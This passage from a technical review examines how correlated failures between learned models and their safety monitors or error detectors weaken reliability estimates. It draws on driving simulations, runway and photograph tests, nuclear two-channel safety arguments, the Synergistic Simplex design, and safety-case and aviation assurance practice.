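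| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes prevented per km | Crashes remaining per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Between C2 and C5, the controller's own crash rate fell by 0.21 per kilometre, but the car with the monitor became no safer. In effect, the controller improved only at avoiding crashes that the monitor could already prevent, much as a new detector in a filter chain can duplicate an old one.

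With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the result was worse. C5 crashed 26 percent less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18 percent more often when both did. Each coverage figure comes from at most 600 crashes, so chance could explain much of that increase. Chance is much less likely to explain the fall in coverage from C2 to C5, which was between 14 and 19 percentage points at every level of traffic.

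Engineers can underestimate crashes if they avoid retesting the monitor by multiplying its original miss rate by the crash rate of each new controller. With the coverage measured on C2, this method predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre for C5 with the monitor, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39 percent too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test the controller and monitor together after every update.

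They present the experiment as proof that this can happen and make no claim about how often it does. Their car was far less safe than any real product, and from C1 to C2 the crash rate almost halved while coverage stayed at 76 percent. Still, the monitor had its own sensor and method, which engineers usually count as good grounds for independence, and its coverage changed anyway because the controller left it a different set of hazards. The same could happen to a pair of error detectors. Updating the main model changes which errors it makes, so it can change how many of them both detectors miss, even if nobody changes the detectors.

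### How few joint misses a test contains

Retesting a pair of detectors after an update requires many labelled errors. One of the simulated driving sets that Henriksson and colleagues assembled in 2019 has 788 ordinary test images, a realistic size for a specialised task. If the main model is wrong on a fifth of them, as in the runway study, the set contains about 158 errors.

As before, two detectors that each miss 10 percent of errors would both miss 1 percent of errors if they failed independently, or 3.7 percent if their failures had a correlation of 0.3. In this set, that is an average of 1.6 or 5.8 joint misses. The table uses the exact binomial method to show what the engineers could conclude from three possible results.

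| Joint misses among 158 errors | Estimated joint miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 2.3% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.15% to 4.5% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 1.4% to 8.1% |

With two joint misses, the top of the interval is 30 times the bottom. The interval includes both 1 percent and 3.7 percent, so the test cannot distinguish independent detectors from substantially correlated ones. The same images give a much better estimate of each detector's own miss rate, between about 6 and 16 percent. But multiplying those two rates to estimate the joint miss rate would assume the independence that the test was supposed to check.

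To estimate a joint miss rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point, engineers need to observe about 15 joint misses, which takes about 1,500 errors by the main model. Collecting that many errors takes 7,500 labelled images if the model is wrong on 20 percent of them, or 75,000 if it is wrong on 2 percent. A set of video frames would have to be larger, because consecutive frames look nearly alike.

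Searching for a good pair makes the problem worse. Ten detectors form 45 pairs. If every pair has a true joint miss rate of 3.7 percent, each has about a 7 percent chance of showing two or fewer joint misses in this test, so on average three of the 45 pairs will look about as good as independent detectors by luck. To learn the chosen pair's true joint miss rate, an engineer has to test it again on images that weren't used to choose it.

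### Conditions that the test set lacks

A confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing the test images, but it is valid only if future errors come from the same population. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same gaps.

Suppose all the test images show clear weather and a detector catches 90 percent of the errors. In use, 30 percent of the errors occur in snow. The test provides no information about errors in snow, so the detector might catch none of them or all of them, and its overall coverage could be anywhere between 63 and 93 percent. Testing on ten times as many clear images would give a more precise estimate of the 90 percent but leave this range almost as wide.

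Engineers can test a detector by adding artificial snow or fog to images, but a result for one kind of change may not apply to another. In Dario and colleagues' runway study, the image test rejected every image with strong noise but did worse than random rejection under medium frosted blur. *TrustLoRA* (2025) points out that changed conditions also make it harder for a model to tell familiar objects from new ones, which is the distinction out-of-distribution detectors rely on.

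Tuning a detector on examples of one unfamiliar condition can even make it worse at detecting others. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a detector that measures how far a model's internal values for an image lie from those for the training images. They kept only the combinations of values that best separated the familiar images from one unfamiliar set. The detector became better at recognising that set and worse at recognising two other unfamiliar sets.

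A classifier learns whatever features distinguish its own classes. A network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same internal values as cats, and the distance detector's AUROC on dogs was 54 percent, barely better than guessing. A detector's ability to recognise a new kind of input depends on features that the main model had no reason to learn, and a test on familiar images cannot show which of those features are missing.

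### Choosing detectors for new data

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to predict which out-of-distribution detector will work best on a new dataset, without using any labels from that dataset. It uses a language model to convert written descriptions of datasets and detectors into numbers, then trains a second model to predict performance from those numbers, based on how well 11 detectors performed on earlier datasets. For a new dataset, the system picks the detector with the highest predicted score.

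On 24 new pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, its choices had a significantly better average rank than those of 11 other selection methods. The test data were not entirely new, because a set of texture photographs is listed for both training and testing, although Qin and colleagues state that no test dataset appeared in training. The language model GPT-4o mini, given only the descriptions, ranked among the top three selection methods even though it chose the same detector every time. *M3OOD* (2025) extends the approach to data that combines several kinds of input.

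A designer needs to know more than a detector's rank, because a highly ranked detector should do better than the alternatives but could still be poor. Qin and colleagues also rank detectors by AUROC on unfamiliar inputs, so even a perfect prediction would not give the share of errors that a detector catches.

Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, show that a detector chosen using earlier data can fail badly. They ran nine detectors on one fixed network, first on everyday photographs and then on microscope images of bowel tissue. The table gives the AUROC of four of them.

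| Detector reads | Everyday photographs | Bowel tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score from the network's outputs | 98.5% | 43.6% |
| Similarity to the names of known classes | 97.7% | 31.2% |
| Confidence | 87.9% | 29.9% |
| Distance from the training data | 93.1% | 79.6% |

The two detectors that did best on these photographs did worse than chance on tissue, tending to rate familiar tissue as stranger than unfamiliar tissue.

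Wisell and Sekeh address this problem by labelling a small sample from the new setting, 150 images in the main test. Their system measures each detector's AUROC on the sample, ignores any detector that does no better than chance, and gives more weight to the better ones among the rest. On separate tissue images, this raised the system's AUROC from 52 to 76 percent, close to the best single detector's 80 percent. A sample of 50 images was enough to exclude all four detectors that were worse than chance, though a sample of 100 excluded only three.

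The system also uses language models to decide which detectors to run on each image, but choosing detectors at random with the same weights worked equally well, so the improvement came from the labelled sample. That sample contained the same kinds of unfamiliar tissue as the test images. The result therefore supports labelling data from a new setting, but it does not show that the weights would suit other kinds of tissue. On stomach tissue from another source, no detector did much better than chance, so choosing among them could not help.

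Both systems judge each detector separately, so neither selects detectors for how well they complement each other. In Wisell and Sekeh's test, a weighted combination of all nine reached 79 percent, slightly below the best detector alone, so the good detectors seem to have added little to one another. A possible reason comes from *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), in which several detectors ranked different kinds of unfamiliar image in very similar order, with flipped or slightly altered photographs closest to the familiar ones and butterflies and handwritten digits further away. In terms of the difficulty function, the same kinds of input were hard for all of these detectors.

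Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, come closest to testing a complementary pair on errors. They use a filter chain that accepts an answer only if an out-of-distribution score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds. They count misclassified familiar images and all unfamiliar images as errors. Adding the out-of-distribution score helped considerably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

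Their main measure uses whichever pair of thresholds gives the best result on the test images, so two scores can never do worse than one. Engineers have to set thresholds before they know the right answers, which may remove some of the gain. To find out, they would need to fix both thresholds and then count the joint misses on new labelled images.

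## Safety arguments that rely on independent failures

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) explains that a safety case starts with claims about what could go wrong and how often that would be tolerable. Engineers then justify the claims with evidence about the system and how they built it.

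The tolerable failure rate of a critical system may be too low to confirm by testing the whole system. If the system has two parts that fail independently, engineers can test each part against a much easier target and multiply the results.

### How many tests independence saves

Suppose a system may fail on at most one demand in a million, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. A system with failure rate p passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the limit, engineers need enough failure-free tests to bring this probability down to 5 percent for a system exactly at the limit:

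N = −ln 0.05 / p, or about 3 / p

A failure-rate limit of one in a million requires about 3 million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

Now suppose the system has two redundant parts, or channels, and fails only if both do. In a filter chain of two detectors, a demand is an error of the main model, and a channel fails when its detector misses the error. If the channels fail independently, each can fail once in a thousand demands and the system will fail only once in a million. Confirming the rate for each channel takes about 3,700 tests rather than 3,000, because the 5 percent risk of a misleading result has to cover both channels. That makes about 7,400 tests in total, compared with 3 million for testing the system as a whole.

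Gottschalk and colleagues apply this calculation to the perception systems of self-driving cars. German traffic in 2019 caused about one death per 250 million kilometres. On their most favourable assumptions, automated cars must be ten times safer, and perception errors may cause half of the remaining deaths. This allows one fatal perception failure per 5 billion kilometres, so a direct test would need 15 billion kilometres without such a failure. At one image every ten metres, that is 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The least favourable assumptions require about 15,000 times as many images.

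The next table uses the favourable assumptions and their formulas.

| Perception system | Each network may fail once in | Images to label |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 5 billion km | 1.5 trillion |
| Two independent networks | 71,000 km | 52 million |
| Three independent networks | 1,700 km | 2.1 million |
| Two networks with a correlation of 0.01 | 50 million km | 37 billion |

(For three networks, Gottschalk and colleagues give 1.54 million images, which leaves out the correction for testing several networks.)

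### What a small correlation costs

In the simpler example, two channels each fail once in a thousand demands. If their failures have a correlation of 0.01, the joint failure rate is

0.001² + 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000011

This failure rate is eleven times the target of one in a million. To meet the target despite the correlation, each channel would have to fail no more than about once in 10,000 demands, and confirming that rate takes ten times as many tests.

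In the driving example, where the networks fail much less often, the same correlation multiplies the number of images by about 700. With a correlation near 0.6, as between the letter networks trained on separate images, two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands would fail together at about 600 times the target rate.

If engineers knew that the correlation was at most 0.01, using two channels would still greatly reduce the number of tests needed. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is low enough for the figures that assume independence to apply takes roughly as many images as testing the whole system directly. Tests can reveal a harmful correlation only through joint failures, and ruling out a joint failure rate above one in a million takes about 3 million tests of both channels together. Two channels therefore reduce testing only if engineers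 have some other reason to believe that the channels fail independently, such as knowledge of how they work.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found an argument that does not assume independent failures. It grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers could plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

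Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail on it.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability that both channels fail is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
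3. Perfection is a property of B as a whole and does not change from one demand to the next. If A fails on a demand, the demand may be a hard one, but this gives no information about whether B is perfect.
4. The two events are therefore independent, and the system fails with probability at most pA × pB.

The result is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Suppose A fails on one in a thousand demands (pA) and B has a one in a hundred chance of being imperfect (pB). Out of 100 versions of B that similar engineering might have produced, 99 never fail and one, at worst, fails whenever A does. Over a million demands, the system would fail up to 1,000 times with the imperfect version and never with the others, an average of at most 10 failures per version. A real plant has only one version of B, so the average reflects uncertainty about whether that version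 is perfect.

The difficulty function gives the same result. On any demand x, the probability that a randomly drawn B fails is at most pB, so the average of θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) is at most pA × pB. Because pB is an upper limit on every demand, the bound avoids the covariance that makes it wrong to multiply ordinary failure rates. But pB can be far larger than B's failure rate. A program that fails once in ten million demands is certainly imperfect, so its pB is 1 and the bound is pA, the same as without B.

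The argument treats pA and pB as known, but an assessor can only estimate them, and a mistake about what the system should do could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that such a common fault exists, and assume that in this case the system always fails:

system failure probability ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

At the time, guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommended claiming a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 for common faults. Setting C to this minimum doubles the bound in the example from 1 to 2 in 100,000. Even if B were certain to be perfect, the bound would still be 1 in 100,000, so the argument could not support a claim of 1 in a million.

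To support a claim that a channel is perfect, engineers need a simple design, a precise specification, a computer-checked proof that the program meets that specification, and extensive tests without a failure. The proof is not enough by itself because the specification could be wrong. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim, and the engineers must then replace the whole channel.

A learned detector can hardly meet this standard. Engineers have no complete specification of a wrong output to use in a proof, and the learned detectors in the runway and photograph tests missed many errors. One known miss sets pB to 1, which makes the bound no better than for the main model alone, although the detector may still be useful.

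A simple rule does not automatically qualify either. The cone rule in the runway system could implement its specification perfectly and still accept a foggy image that the network gets wrong. The argument works only if B stops every dangerous failure of A. Designers can make this more realistic by limiting the claim to one kind of danger that a simple check can fully cover.

### Synergistic Simplex

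*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) limits the claim in this way. Its design for self-driving cars belongs to the Simplex family, which pairs a complex component with a simple one that engineers can verify. A neural network drives the car, and a separate safety layer looks for obstacles the network missed.

The safety layer uses a laser scanner and a geometric method without machine learning. It is certain to detect a stationary obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

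y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the method. From this line, engineers calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle within these limits, the safety layer brakes.

The guarantee covers every such obstacle, no matter which ones the network misses, so retraining the network cannot weaken it. By contrast, Terrosi and colleagues found that their laser-scanner monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes as the car's controller learned.

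An earlier version of the design treated everything in its field of view as a danger and often braked for obstacles in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the safety layer use the network's estimate of lane positions. The layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues write that safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using such unverified information, so they have to explain why it is acceptable here.

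They explain independence with a diagram that has an arrow from one function to another if the second depends on the first. Lane detection counts as independent of obstacle detection if no chain of arrows leads from either one to the other. The safety layer may not use a function that feeds the network's obstacle detection, such as image preparation, because one fault could then cause errors in both the network and its check. They also exclude functions that depend on obstacle detection, because these would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

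Under this condition, they prove that a failure of the network's obstacle detection alone cannot make the system fail, as long as lane detection is correct.

This is a weaker kind of independence than multiplying failure rates requires. The definition allows a third function to feed both lane detection and obstacle detection, and the two do use the same sensor data. Low sun could make the network miss a parked car and misplace the lane at the same time. The laser scanner would still find the car, but the safety layer might place it in the next lane and only release the throttle, whereas the earlier version would have braked.

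Bansal and colleagues accept a higher risk with the new safety layer than with the earlier version when both functions fail, and they exclude this case from their guarantee. If every fault has an even chance of passing from one function to the next, their formulas imply that the system fails in 75 percent of such cases without a safety layer, 50 percent with the earlier version and 62.5 percent with the new one.

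The guarantee also excludes sensor faults, brake failures, speeds above the limit, and obstacles too low for their distance. It excludes moving obstacles too, unless they are moving away from the car.

In a driving simulator, Bansal and colleagues made the network miss obstacles by replaying its actions from an empty road. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs using the network alone, but never crashed with either version of the safety layer. With an obstacle in the next lane, the car finished one run in ten with the earlier version and seven in ten with the new one. These runs support the claim that lane information prevents unnecessary stops. They give no evidence on how often lane and obstacle detection fail together, because Bansal and colleagues tested only scenarios where lane detection was correct.

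### Safety-case templates

Designers who cannot find a complete check have to argue for independence in other ways. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, for safety cases covering autonomous systems with learned components. The templates separate claims, arguments and evidence. They also include "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, which engineers must answer.

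One template combines a learned sensor with three guards and a recovery action, such as slowing down. The environment guard checks whether conditions resemble those the designers planned for. The health guard checks whether the network is working reliably, for example by changing the input slightly and seeing whether its answer changes. The behaviour guard checks whether values stay within permitted ranges.

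The template keeps machine learning out of the guards because they need stronger assurance than the sensor, and learning could make them impossible to verify. However, Bloomfield and colleagues discuss a guard that uses a confidence value learned by the network itself, though they doubt that this would be diverse enough on its own.

In some of the example claims for a safety case, two detection algorithms receive images from different cameras, and each finds 85 percent of vehicles. The claim that both miss a vehicle only 2 percent of the time comes from multiplying 15 percent by itself, which assumes that their misses are independent. If the misses had a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be about 6 percent.

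Bloomfield and colleagues call these examples speculative and list evidence of independent failures as a requirement for this one. In another example, the claim is that road tests have shown sensor failures to be independent "with 90% confidence". Tests can show that any dependence is probably below some limit, but not that failures are exactly independent, so it would be more useful to claim an upper limit on the joint miss rate.

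Their list of defeaters includes the main objections to independence. A guard and a sensor may use a similar data stream, depend on the same external service, such as GPS, or find the same situations difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest three replies:

- Give the guard a different type of input. This has the best experimental support, since different views of the same digits reduced shared failures far more than separate training images did.
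- Run the guard on a different computer. This protects against a computer fault but does nothing about an image that is hard for both components.
- Accept some dependence, justify how much there is and include it in the calculation. This is the most realistic reply, but it gives up much of the saving in tests.

Rain makes several sensors less accurate, but they will probably make different mistakes, so comparing their answers can reveal the problem. This comparison helps less with detectors that only accept or reject. But if none of the detectors has learned to recognise an object because it was missing from the training data, they may all miss it every time.

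### Aviation design patterns

Aircraft designers have long paired complex functions with simpler monitors. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the usual design patterns still work when the complex function is a neural network. Civil aviation assigns each function a development assurance level from A to E, with the strictest process for A. With ordinary software, engineers can develop the complex function to level C and its monitor to level A, and the pair can then perform a level A task. This gives credit for redundancy without multiplying failure rates.

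Fenn and colleagues describe what the development rules, as they stood in early 2023, require before a learned function can receive this credit:

- The learned function must itself reach at least level C, and the designers may claim the reduction only once in the whole design.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

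They think designers could keep the monitor from failing by separating the two components, but find it unclear whether anyone can meet the other two requirements. Complete detection is especially hard to achieve, as none of the three runway detectors caught even a quarter of the network's errors. Separation is easier but achieves less, because it stops a failure from spreading but doesn't prevent both components from missing the same image.

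A monitor also has to interpret the input to some extent. For many conventional functions, it can check whether an output makes sense for a given input. A monitor that receives only the runway network's box can check the box's size and position, but not whether it surrounds a runway or a straight road. If the monitor also receives the image, it has to solve another perception problem, which may require another learned component.

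One reply is to give the monitor its own sensor for conditions known to harm the network, such as poor visibility. The monitor can then stay simple and doesn't depend on the camera. But it covers only causes of failure that engineers already understand, so it would accept a clear image of a misleading road.

Fenn and colleagues also report a 2020 objection from Jha and colleagues that the main system's perception will surely be better than the monitor's. Jha and colleagues propose that the monitor use the main system's inputs to build a model of the surroundings. That gives the monitor more information, but a dirty lens or a scene with too little detail can then mislead both systems. Fenn and colleagues leave the safety of this alternative to future work.

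A monitor and a network can also fail together if they share a data stream. If both receive images prepared by the same software, that software needs the same assurance level as the monitor. This reduces the risk of programming faults, but a distant vehicle could still disappear when the software shrinks an image exactly as specified.

### What regulators ask for

The aviation requirements cover the development process, separation and detection, but do not require a measured joint miss rate. Fenn and colleagues note that the machine-learning guidance then being prepared by the European aviation regulator and two standards bodies also based assurance mainly on the development process. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a trend in newer standards, such as UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles, towards stating what a safety case must achieve without prescribing how. Under such standards, engineers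 can use joint miss counts as evidence, but they can also rely on a weaker argument if the assessor accepts it.

Littlewood and Rushby expect the safety case for a multi-channel system to analyse anything that could make all the channels fail. Engineers have established methods, such as common cause analysis and zonal safety analysis, for finding shared mechanisms, but they have less expertise in finding shared assumptions. Learned detectors can share training images, labels and a pretrained network, which may not appear in a diagram of the running system's data flow. An analysis of common causes therefore has to cover how engineers built the detectors as well as how they connected them.
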